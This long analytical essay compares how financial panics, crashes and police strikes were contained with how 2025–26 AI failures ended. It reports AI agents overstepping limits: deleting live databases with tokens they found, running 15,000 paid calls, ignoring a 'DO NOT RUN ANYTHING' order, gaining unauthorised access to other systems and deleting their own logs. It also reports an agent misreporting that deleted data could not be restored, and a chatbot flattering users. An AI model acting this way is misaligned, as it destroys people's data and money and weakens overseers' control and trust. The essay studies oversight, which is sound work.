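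Suppose a shock pushes output 1% below normal. Over the next three years the gap grows to 2%, 2.8% and 3.2%. Output then recovers and overshoots, and it is 6.3% above normal eight years after the low point. The next slump is deeper than the first.

Suppose the government spends just enough to hold the gap at 2% for one extra year, then stops. Because output is no longer falling, firms stop cutting investment, and the gap shrinks to 1.6% the following year. The next boom peaks at about 4% instead of 6.3%. The extra spending gives the economy a new starting point, which is how Ferri and Minsky think thwarting systems work. But the swings keep growing from there, so the government will have to step in again.

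If firms invested only 0.8 times the change in income, the swings would die out by themselves. In this model, the two views differ only over that multiple, which is hard to estimate from history because the record already includes the effects of the interventions.

Ferri and Minsky draw two conclusions, which they call theorems but argue for in words. The first is that conventions, constraints and interventions can give an unstable economy "a semblance of stability". The second is that the result will always fall short of the theoretical best, because policymakers notice trouble late and correct it imperfectly. They add that people who run up against a constraint will believe they could do better without it, so even a thwarting system that works creates opponents.

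Their historical evidence is weaker. They point out that laissez-faire economies failed almost everywhere in the 1930s, while the successful economies after the Second World War had big, interventionist governments. Too much else changed between those periods for the comparison to be conclusive, and the United States already had a central bank when its banks collapsed in the 1930s. The economist Christina Romer also argued in 1986 that the American economy before 1930 looks more volatile than it was because the statistics from that period are cruder.

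### Why a stop that works must keep changing

A thwarting system can lose its effect because people learn how it works. Ferri and Minsky give the example of postwar American wages. Employers and unions broadly accepted that wages should rise each year by about 3% plus the previous year's inflation, and banks lent businesses whatever they needed to pay those wages. As long as productivity also grew by about 3% a year, this kept demand steady without raising prices.

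Suppose productivity growth then falls to 1%. Wages still rise by 3%, so the cost of making each product rises by about 2%, and firms pass this on in prices. Next year's wage rise includes that 2%, so inflation reaches about 4%, and then 6%. Ferri and Minsky say that wage setting did start to drive inflation after a burst of large pay rises in 1968 and 1969. The rule and the willing banks, which had been stabilising, became destabilising. Nasica (1999), in *Thwarting systems and institutional dynamics or how to stabilize an unstable economy*, likewise concludes that institutions stay effective only if they change in response to what private firms and investors do.

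Minsky's best-known claim is that stability itself encourages people to take risks. Sinapi (2011), in *Institutional Prerequisites of Financial Fragility within Minsky’s Financial Instability Hypothesis*, explains it through three kinds of borrower. Suppose a firm must pay $5 million in interest this year and repay $10 million of its loan. If it earns $15 million, it can pay both, which Minsky calls *hedge* finance. If it earns $8 million, it can pay the interest but must renew the loan (*speculative* finance). If it earns $3 million, it must borrow more or sell assets just to pay the interest (*Ponzi* finance). Minsky argued that speculative and Ponzi finance become more common over a long run of good years, until a rise in interest rates or a fall in asset prices can start a crisis.

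If Minsky is right, a removal test in finance can mislead. Banks that expect a rescue may hold less cash and lend more freely, so if the rescuer suddenly disappeared, the crash could be worse than in an economy that had never had one. The test would show how much the present system depends on its corrector, but would exaggerate how unstable a system that developed without one would be.

### The case for leaving markets alone

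Critics of intervention also argue from incentives. If lenders expect the government to cover their losses, they will make worse loans, so a rescue helps cause the next boom and crisis. Ferri and Minsky partly agree. They think the belief that the authorities will not allow a serious depression helps to prevent one, but that it can become destabilising in other circumstances.

The critics also dispute what causes the instability. In the theories of Milton Friedman and Robert Lucas, as Ferri and Minsky describe them, business cycles begin with unexpected changes in the money supply that people misread. A central bank that is supposed to correct a downturn can therefore cause one. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the severity of the Depression largely on the US Federal Reserve, which let the money supply shrink by about a third between 1929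 and 1933.

That is strong evidence that a central bank can fail badly, but weaker evidence that markets would have corrected themselves, because Friedman and Schwartz thought the Federal Reserve should have acted more forcefully to stop the shrinkage. To test whether markets correct themselves, we need panics that no central bank could end.

### Panics before central banks

The United States had no central bank from 1836 until 1914. It had several severe banking panics in that time, including those of 1873, 1893 and 1907, and all of them ended.

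Private organisations did much to end financial panics. Banks in large cities belonged to clearing houses, where they settled payments with each other. *Clearing House Currency* describes how clearing houses began to lend during panics. A member running short of cash applied to a loan committee. If the committee judged the bank sound, it arranged a loan from a member with plenty of reserves, usually at 6% a year. Clearing houses could also suspend convertibility, meaning that members jointly refused to turn deposits into cash. McSherry and Wilson (2013) cite earlier research that describes clearing houses as private lenders of last resort that also restrained their members' risk-taking.

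These panics therefore show that institutions other than a central bank can correct a panic. A committee that inspects a bank's books and decides whether to lend is still separate from the depositors queuing outside, so these cases aren't evidence that panics stop by themselves.

The panic of 1907 shows how patchy this protection was. The Knickerbocker Trust, a large New York institution outside the clearing house, paid out about $8 million in three hours on 22 October and then closed. The banker J. P. Morgan had declined to rescue it, but he organised loans for other institutions over the following days. The US Treasury also placed $25 million in New York banks. Many banks restricted cash withdrawals until early January. Robert Bruner and Sean Carr report in *The Panic of 1907* that industrial production fell by 11% and unemployment rose from under 3% to 8%. The economy had begun to weaken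 before October, so the panic caused only part of this.

The panic of 1893 did more damage. Roughly 500 banks closed, at least temporarily, and unemployment stayed above 10% from 1894 to 1898, even by Romer's relatively low estimates.

Installing a new corrector can disable an older backup. Friedman and Schwartz argue that without the Federal Reserve, banks would probably have restricted withdrawals together in 1930, as they did in 1907. Instead, the banks left the problem to the Federal Reserve, which did too little, and about 9,000 of them failed by 1933.

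Canada better supports the view that markets can limit their own panics. It had no central bank until 1935, yet none of its banks failed in the Depression. Its few large banks had branches across the country, so a bad harvest in one province could not easily ruin them. This seems to have made the system less prone to panic. But Lawrence Kryzanowski and Gordon Roberts argued in 1993 that most of the large Canadian banks were insolvent at market prices, and that depositors stayed because they expected the government to support the banks. If so, Canada's stability depended partly on the expectation of external correction, even though the government never had to intervene.

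### Five seconds in May 2010

Modern panics leave better records of when things happened. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The firm's program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

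Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The fall triggered a preset limit that paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The seller had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising, so an end to the selling cannot explain the turn. The market lacked buyers, and the pause gave them time to place orders. The close timing makes it plausible that the pause stopped the fall, but buyers tempted by low prices might have arrived a few seconds later anyway. CME Group (2010), Duffy's company, was not a neutral judge, since it cited the episode when it urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere.

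The pause did not cover individual shares, where the disorder continued. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00 without a pause, and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades. Without the cancellations, many investors would have suffered large losses within minutes.

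The trading halts of March 2020 are a reason not to give pauses too much credit. As COVID-19 spread, all American share trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days, each time after a 7% fall. The MWCB Working Group, which studied the halts, concluded that they "worked as intended", but the S&P 500 still closed down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March. The halts gave traders time to think, and many kept selling because the bad news was real.

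### The Bank of England and the pension funds

In September 2022, a fall in the price of British government bonds, or *gilts*, risked causing further falls. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that borrow money to buy more gilts. A fund that holds £100 of gilts and owes £50 has £50 of capital. If gilts fall by 30%, its holding is worth £70 and its capital shrinks to £20. To get back to owing half the value of its gilts, the fund must sell £30 worth or ask its investors for more money. If many funds sell at once, prices fall further and all of them have to sell again.

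Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave Parliament a day-by-day account. On Friday 23 September the government announced planned tax cuts, gilt prices fell, and fund managers first told the Bank they were worried. By Monday evening, their reports implied they might have to quickly sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a market that traded about £12 billion a day. Prices recovered slightly on Tuesday morning and then fell sharply. That evening several managers warned that some funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning.

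Bank staff worked overnight on a plan, and late on Wednesday morning the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, dropped by more than one percentage point that day. No daily fall since at least 2000 had exceeded 0.3 points. The Bank responded about five days after the first warnings, on the same morning that it expected some of the funds to start winding up.

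Cunliffe wrote that without the purchases, many of the funds would have had debts larger than their assets, and the pension schemes' investments in them would have been worth nothing. The banks that had lent to the funds might then have sold the gilts they held as security. Those sales would have pushed gilt prices lower, forced other institutions to sell, and perhaps made borrowing suddenly more expensive for households and businesses. He wrote more firmly that the funds would have failed than that the wider economy would have been damaged.

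This account of what the rescue prevented comes from the Bank of England, which carried it out. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts rejected the idea of a widespread collapse of pension schemes. The Pensions Regulator said most schemes had sensible plans for meeting demands for cash. Cunliffe also acknowledged that some schemes might be better off overall, because higher yields reduce the present value of the pensions they have promised. But a solvent scheme can still be unable to raise cash by the next morning, and the Bank was mainly worried about forced sales. Prices would have stopped falling once they were low enough to attract other buyers, but nobody knows how low that would have been.

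In its first six operations, the Bank bought only £3.7 billion of gilts, less than it had offered to buy in a single day. Much of the effect seems to have come from sellers and buyers knowing that the Bank was ready to buy.

But pressure returned in October, especially in gilts whose payments rise with inflation, according to a second letter from Cunliffe (2022). The Bank had never bought these gilts and had to build the capacity to do so before it could start on 11 October. By the time it stopped buying on 14 October, the funds had raised tens of billions of pounds. The government also withdrew some of its tax cuts on 14 and 17 October, so the Bank's purchases don't fully explain the calm that followed.

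### A bank run in eight hours

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies in California. It had invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

The next day, Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, nearly a quarter of all deposits, according to the state's banking regulator, California DFPI (2023). The regulator says social media and digital banking sped up the run. In 2008, customers of the American bank Washington Mutual took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion. Silicon Valley Bank ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million, according to California DFPI's *Order Taking Possession* (2023).

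Supervisors had worried about Silicon Valley Bank for more than a year before it failed, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). A new supervisory team began its assessment in September 2021 and considered lowering the bank's ratings. Officials put off the decision for six months to collect more evidence, and the team sent the lower ratings on 17 August 2022, more than 11 months after it had begun. In June 2022, a separate monitoring group at the Federal Reserve had listed the bank's parent among the companies with the largest unrealised losses on their bonds. In November, the supervisors formally criticised how the bank managed its interest-rate risk and planned another downgrade, but the bank failed before they finished it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the supervision "too deliberative".

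The supervisors' assessment took about a thousand times as long as the first day of the run. This comparison is a little unfair, because the bank's weaknesses had built up over years and the supervisors had time to deal with them before anyone panicked, but they were slow even so. California's order said the bank had been financially sound before 9 March, although the Federal Reserve had told the bank in September that it was not well managed.

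The authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, when customers were trying to withdraw another $100 billion. The two days' requests came to about 86% of deposits, so little of the bank would have remained if the run had been left to exhaust itself. The bigger danger was that depositors at other banks would withdraw their money too. On 12 March the government closed a second bank, Signature, guaranteed all deposits at both, and offered other banks emergency loans. Most of the panic subsided, although First Republic, another Californian bank, failed on 1 May. In May the deposit insurer estimated its loss from Silicon Valley Bank alone at $16.1 billion.

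### When the police stop work

Police strikes are close to removal tests for crime. On 7 October 1969 the police in Montreal stopped work for about 16 hours. According to Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002), people robbed six banks, looted about a hundred shops, set twelve fires and caused $3 million in damage. Two people died in shootings. Bank robberies were common in Montreal anyway, so the looting is better evidence of what the police had been preventing. Some of the worst violence came from an existing dispute, in which taxi drivers attacked a limousine company that had the exclusive right to pick up passengers at the airport. Soldiers arrived and the province ordered the police back to work, so the city did not return to normal by itself.

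A longer strike began in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo in February 2017. The law forbids military police, who patrol the streets, to strike, so their relatives blocked the gates of their barracks. A police union counted more than 120 killings in the first week, about five times the previous year's average of roughly 23 a week. The union's count rose more slowly in the second week, when the strike continued but about 3,000 soldiers and federal officers were on the streets. This suggests that the soldiers provided the external correction that the police normally provide, although some of the killings may have been score-settling that could not have continued at that pace anyway.

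Other strikes had little visible effect. Erdwin Pfuhl's *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (1983) examined reported crime in 11 American cities where police went on strike in the 1970s and found no significant or consistent rise. New York had no obvious crime wave when most of its patrol officers stayed off the streets for about five days in January 1971.

These results are weaker evidence against the effect of policing on crime than they seem. Victims may not bother to report a burglary when nobody will come, so reported crime can stay flat while actual crime rises. In New York, detectives and senior officers kept working, and the strikers said they would still answer serious emergencies. Very cold weather probably kept many people indoors. But Pfuhl's findings do rule out the simplest view, that a city falls into chaos whenever its police walk out. Most people don't loot even when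 they could get away with it, and those who would may take a few days to realise that they can.

An older and much longer period without police helps to explain which crimes the police hold down. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, and unarmed watchmen took over until the war ended the following May. Johannes Andenaes's *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966) reports that robberies in Copenhagen had already risen during the war, from about ten a year in 1939 to ten a month in 1943. After the arrests they rose to more than a hundred a month, and thefts reported to insurers increased at least tenfold. Wartime shortages may account for some of this, but fraud and embezzlement do not seem to have risen much. Victims of those crimes usually know who did it, so offenders still had reason to fear being caught.

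## What has ended AI failures so far?

Records of AI failures often give exact times, because computers log when each command runs, but they are less precise about how the failures ended, because the people who write about them usually care more about the damage. In the six cases below, from 2025 and 2026, nobody attacked the AI system, and the records are detailed enough to work out roughly what stopped it.

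| Failure | How long it ran | What ended it | Would it have gone on otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | 9 seconds | Nothing left to delete | No |
| Coding agent deletes 48,000 files | 103 seconds | Task finished | No |
| Accounting agent repeats paid calls | Under an hour | Probably the operator | Probably |
| ChatGPT flatters its users | 3 days until the first fix, 5 until full withdrawal | Developer | Yes |
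| Grok posts antisemitic messages | 16 hours | Developer | Probably |
| Shopkeeping agent claims to be human | About a day | The agent itself, after people challenged it | Unclear |

No preset limit ended any of these failures, and an outside authority acted in only one of them, after the developer.

### Deletions that ran to the end

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a test copy of its system. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

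The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that the token could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent one command to Railway, which hosted the data, and nine seconds later the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

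The deletion stopped because it was complete. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but about 65 times as long as the deletion took. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup.

Railway later recovered the missing data, according to Tom's Hardware and to Abdelwahab, who writes on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had kept a snapshot of the volume elsewhere, which did not stop the agent but made most of the harm temporary. The same recovery would not have worked for every deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the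 same help. Railway's staff replied that the two situations were very different.

Reports of the PocketOS case conflict. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", which was true on the Saturday but not after the recovery. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) correctly reports that the data came back two days later but wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product. The two companies involved also disagree. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that it did, but that its setup process made it easy to create a token with too much power.

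The second deletion is less certain, because it rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had allegedly deleted 48,218 of the developer's files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had asked the agent to test some repairs on copies of the files and leave the originals alone, but the test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. When the agent cleared the area, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.

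Both failures were self-limiting in the way an unfought house fire is, so the size of the loss depended on how much the agent could reach. If the pointers had led to ten times as many files, the same clean-up would presumably have deleted ten times as many.

The agent's lack of a harmful goal helped a little. The PocketOS token worked for everything in the company's Railway account, so an agent that wanted to harm the company could have deleted the rest too. This agent was trying to fix a login problem and deleted one volume, but that volume held the data PocketOS most needed.

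### A loop with no end of its own

The accounting agent's case is different because its task could not finish. The account comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a trade publication in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) relays the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

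A global financial company had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts, with permission to change its billing databases. One record contained a corrupted empty value, and the agent's formatting tool failed on it. The agent kept retrying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

Churchill writes that someone caught the agent but doesn't say who or how. The operator is the most likely candidate. The company is unnamed, so there is no first-hand account to check.

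The agent would probably have continued, because each failed repair led to another attempt and nothing was going to change the corrupted value. Agents sometimes give up or run out of room for their working notes, but this one had made 15,000 calls without doing either. At the same rate, a loop running from 8 p.m. on a Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would have cost about $3 million.

Two similar cases come from a small news site, so they deserve more caution. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large servers for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a coding agent turned one request into 826 tasks and used about $78,000 of computing before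 anyone noticed. According to Cross, nobody had set a spending cap in either case.

### Why preset limits are missing

A $500 spending cap would have stopped the accounting agent after roughly 150 calls, in well under a minute, because its calls cost about $3.30 each on average. Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents with a budget for every task, points out that a billing dashboard is no substitute for a cap because it only shows money already spent.

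Preset limits may have ended many failures that nobody wrote about. Few people would publish an article about an agent that wasted $500 and then hit its spending cap. The absence of preset limits from the table is therefore no evidence that they rarely work.

Written instructions are a much weaker limit. The rules for PocketOS's agent prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked afterwards what had happened, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane concluded that the systems an agent acts on should enforce the limits, rather than "a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey".

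Software can also fail to enforce a limit. Crane describes a December 2025 incident with Cursor's Plan Mode, which should keep the agent from making changes until the user approves them. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Crane was in a dispute with Cursor when writing this, but the example is important because the preset limit and the user's order both failed at once.

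### Failures that developers ended

A flattering version of ChatGPT ran for days rather than seconds and reached far more people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised users too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response delay was therefore about three days. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put the number of active users at the time at 500 million.

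OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

Users helped both to cause the failure and to end it. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints from users.

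Without those complaints and OpenAI's monitoring, the flattery would have continued. Nothing in a conversation would have made it wear off, and many people enjoyed it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so the next one might have been months away, and it might not have fixed the problem.

This fault was consistent, so it isn't an example of incoherent AI, though it is still useful evidence about correctors. OpenAI could undo the change for everyone at once, a great advantage that doctors and police forces don't have. But people had to notice the problem first, and this one was unusually easy to notice.

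The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed even more obviously. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. A Turkish court, the only outside authority involved in any of these cases, ordered a block on some of Grok's posts the next day, when xAI was already deleting messages. In its apology, xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Most of the other failures ended before a regulator could have heard of them.

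### Agents that notice their own mistakes

If agents reliably noticed their mistakes and stopped in time, this would be a reassuring form of self-limitation, because the model would keep the ability with every new user. It would also be the best available evidence that incoherent AI does limited damage.

Agents do correct many small mistakes. A coding agent routinely writes a program, runs tests and corrects the program when a test fails. Whoever wrote the tests deserves some of the credit, and the next user may not have any tests, but the agent still has to diagnose and fix the fault. The developer who lost 48,000 files had completed ten other recovery tasks without trouble, but we know about those ten only because the eleventh went wrong.

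The best-known longer failure to end from within involved a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped Anthropic with the experiment. According to Anthropic's report, on 31 March the model described a restocking conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the model threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

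When staff objected that a language model could not do this, the agent sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had made it think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to running the shop.

Nobody reset the agent, so this is an exception to the pattern in Vending-Bench, where models rarely recovered from a meltdown. But people had challenged the agent several times, and it recovered by inventing another false story rather than by finding its mistake. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know why the episode began or how the agent recovered. On another date, the agent might not have had such a convenient explanation.

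In other cases the agent noticed too late. After deleting the 48,000 files, Claude Code wrote to the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." By then, most of the saved history that could have restored the files was also gone. The honest warning could still have prevented further damage, such as the developer saving new work over the space the deleted files had occupied. But to prevent the loss itself, an agent has to notice its mistake before it does something irreversible, and this mistake looked like ordinary cleaning until it was finished.

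An agent that notices a mistake can also make it worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 the agent, while trying to undo an earlier error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Abdelwahab thinks this is typical, and writes that agents tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab gives no figures, and Railway had an obvious interest in blaming the agent, but the accounting loop also fits this description.

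An agent's account of the damage can also be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

There is good evidence that agents catch small errors during ordinary work, but little that they stop themselves once a serious failure is under way. Even if agents often did stop themselves, evidence of it would be hard to find, because an agent that stops just before deleting a database causes no incident to report.

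### What collections of incidents leave out

Six cases are too few to show how common each ending is. The largest collection of AI failures without an attacker seems to be Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188. Cyera sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. The report's figures are also inconsistent, with 10 cases of financial harm in a chart and 19 in the text.

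The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, and the OECD's monitor also covers it. Neither of these public databases has a product to sell, but both draw mainly on news reports, so they collect the failures that journalists heard about and found interesting. They are useful for finding cases and checking dates. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without trouble, and they were not designed to record what ended each failure.

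An earlier loss at Railway shows how much publicity can matter. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS did. The deletion had used the same type of command, and a Railway employee replied that it was immediate and permanent. That loss made no headlines. After the PocketOS deletion became famous, Railway recovered the data and then changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours. Anyone who knew only about PocketOS would think these deletions had been easier to reverse than they were.

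The most important omissions are failures nobody has noticed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone undetected for months. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and is spending $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for more. Some of these agents were pursuing a clear aim, such as finding the answers to a test, so they are not examples of incoherence. But an aimless failure that caused no obvious trouble could go unnoticed for just as long. For example, an agent might occasionally enter a wrong figure in a company's accounts.

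Evidence is sometimes lost, too. Cross reports that the agent in the $78,000 case deleted most of its own logs. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, and the financial company in Mandiant's report has stayed anonymous. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents may fill some of these gaps.

The known cases omit failures that agents or spending caps stopped early, which makes AI look more dangerous than it is. They also omit failures that nobody has found, which makes AI look safer and correctors look quicker than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

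### What a record of contained failures proves

Even if we had a complete list of 100 failures and none had led to a disaster, we could only rule out a disaster rate much above 3%, not a rate of 1%. If 3% of failures led to a disaster, we would still see 100 in a row without one about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). With thousands of failures a year, a 1% rate would mean dozens of disasters.

The calculation also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones. The failures on such a list would have happened with operators, developers and backups in place, so they would be evidence about AI together with those protections. To learn what would happen without them, we would need removal tests. The nearest example among these cases is that of the Railway customer who got no snapshot.

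People also tend to draw too much comfort from a lucky escape. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. It argues that organisations count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards.

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors judged a manager in charge of a space mission. Everyone read about the same kind of questionable decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or had a problem that would have ruined it except for good luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose mission failed. The decisions were equally bad in all three versions, so the participants were largely rewarding luck.

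In the second set of studies, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened to damage its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often wheels failed, but told only one group that the rover had already come through storms safely. That group was more willing to drive on.

Some of this could be sensible learning, because a safe crossing is evidence that storms are less dangerous than the data suggest. But the evidence is slight. If wheels fail in 40% of storms, a rover would still survive three storms in a row about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Dillon and Tinsley also found that people could feel safer without lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

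How people see a near miss can reverse the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested people's choices about hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

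The effect may not apply to every kind of decision. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that narrowly avoided losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they had to guess what others would do, but not how individuals valued insurance on their own. None of these experiments involved AI, and engineers who investigate failures for a living may be harder to reassure than study volunteers.

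Railway took the PocketOS deletion as a warning, even though the data was recovered. It made deletions reversible and promised to review how it issues access tokens. A company that heard only about the recovery might conclude that its own agents could safely keep the same permissions.

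## How quickly must a corrector act to contain an AI failure?

How quickly a corrector must act depends on how the harm grows before anyone responds. AI failures can do harm in three ways, and the value of a quick response differs among them.

*One-shot harm* is complete before anyone can respond. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would have struggled to stop it. The only safeguards are backups and prevention, such as giving the agent a token that cannot delete live data.

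*Accumulating harm* grows in proportion to the response delay. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour cost its owner more than $800 a minute, so stopping it in half the time would have saved about half the money. The delay includes the time it takes someone to notice the failure, decide what to do and do it. If noticing takes 50 minutes, deciding takes 8 and switching the agent off takes 2, an instant off switch would save only 2 of the 60 minutes.

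*Spreading harm* multiplies the longer the corrector takes to act, because each affected machine, person or account affects others. None of the six AI failures in the previous section clearly spread like this, although one coding agent turned a single request into 826 tasks.

A failure can also change shape. Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses built up over years, and then fear spread among its depositors within a day.

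### The capacity threshold

Spreading harm can outgrow its corrector. Suppose N machines are infected, the number grows at a rate r per hour, and the corrector can clean at most m machines an hour. Then

dN/dt = rN − m

The growth term, rN, gets larger as the outbreak grows, but m stays the same. The two are equal when N = m/r, the capacity threshold, and any outbreak larger than that keeps growing.

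For a process that doubles every hour, r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If the corrector can clean 100 machines an hour, the threshold is 100/0.69, or about 144 machines. An outbreak that starts with one machine reaches that size in a little over 7 hours if nobody acts. If the outbreak doubles every ten minutes instead, r is about 4.16 and the threshold is about 24 machines.

| Doubling time | Capacity threshold (m = 100 an hour) | Time to reach it from one machine |
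|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 144 | 7.2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 24 | 46 minutes |
| 1 minute | 2.4 | 76 seconds |

Faster growth therefore reduces the corrector's time in two ways: the outbreak doubles more quickly, and it needs fewer doublings to reach the threshold, which is lower. From the first row to the second, the outbreak grows six times as fast, but the time available shrinks by a factor of more than nine.

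Even below the threshold, a short delay can make the cleanup take much longer. In the hourly case, a corrector who starts after six hours faces 64 infected machines and cleans them all in about 50 minutes. One who starts after seven hours faces 128 and needs more than three hours. One who starts after eight hours faces 256, and despite constant cleaning, more than 1,000 are infected three hours later.

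Hiring more people adds little time. Doubling the corrector's capacity doubles the threshold, but this gives the corrector only one more doubling time, which is an hour in the first row and ten minutes in the second. To have seven hours to act against the process that doubles every ten minutes, the corrector would need to clean about 18 trillion machines an hour. Slowing the process helps far more. If a preset limit cut the growth rate in the second row to a tenth, the threshold would rise to 240 and the time available would rise from 46 minutes to about 13 hours.

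The formula assumes a corrector that handles cases one at a time, like a team of technicians. Some correctors can act on every case at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, and the size of the outbreak then matters much less. The formula also leaves out depletion, which stops an outbreak when it has no machines left to spread to.

### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

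A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Researchers have measured the spread of worms unusually well, although people write worms deliberately, so they aren't examples of incoherent AI.

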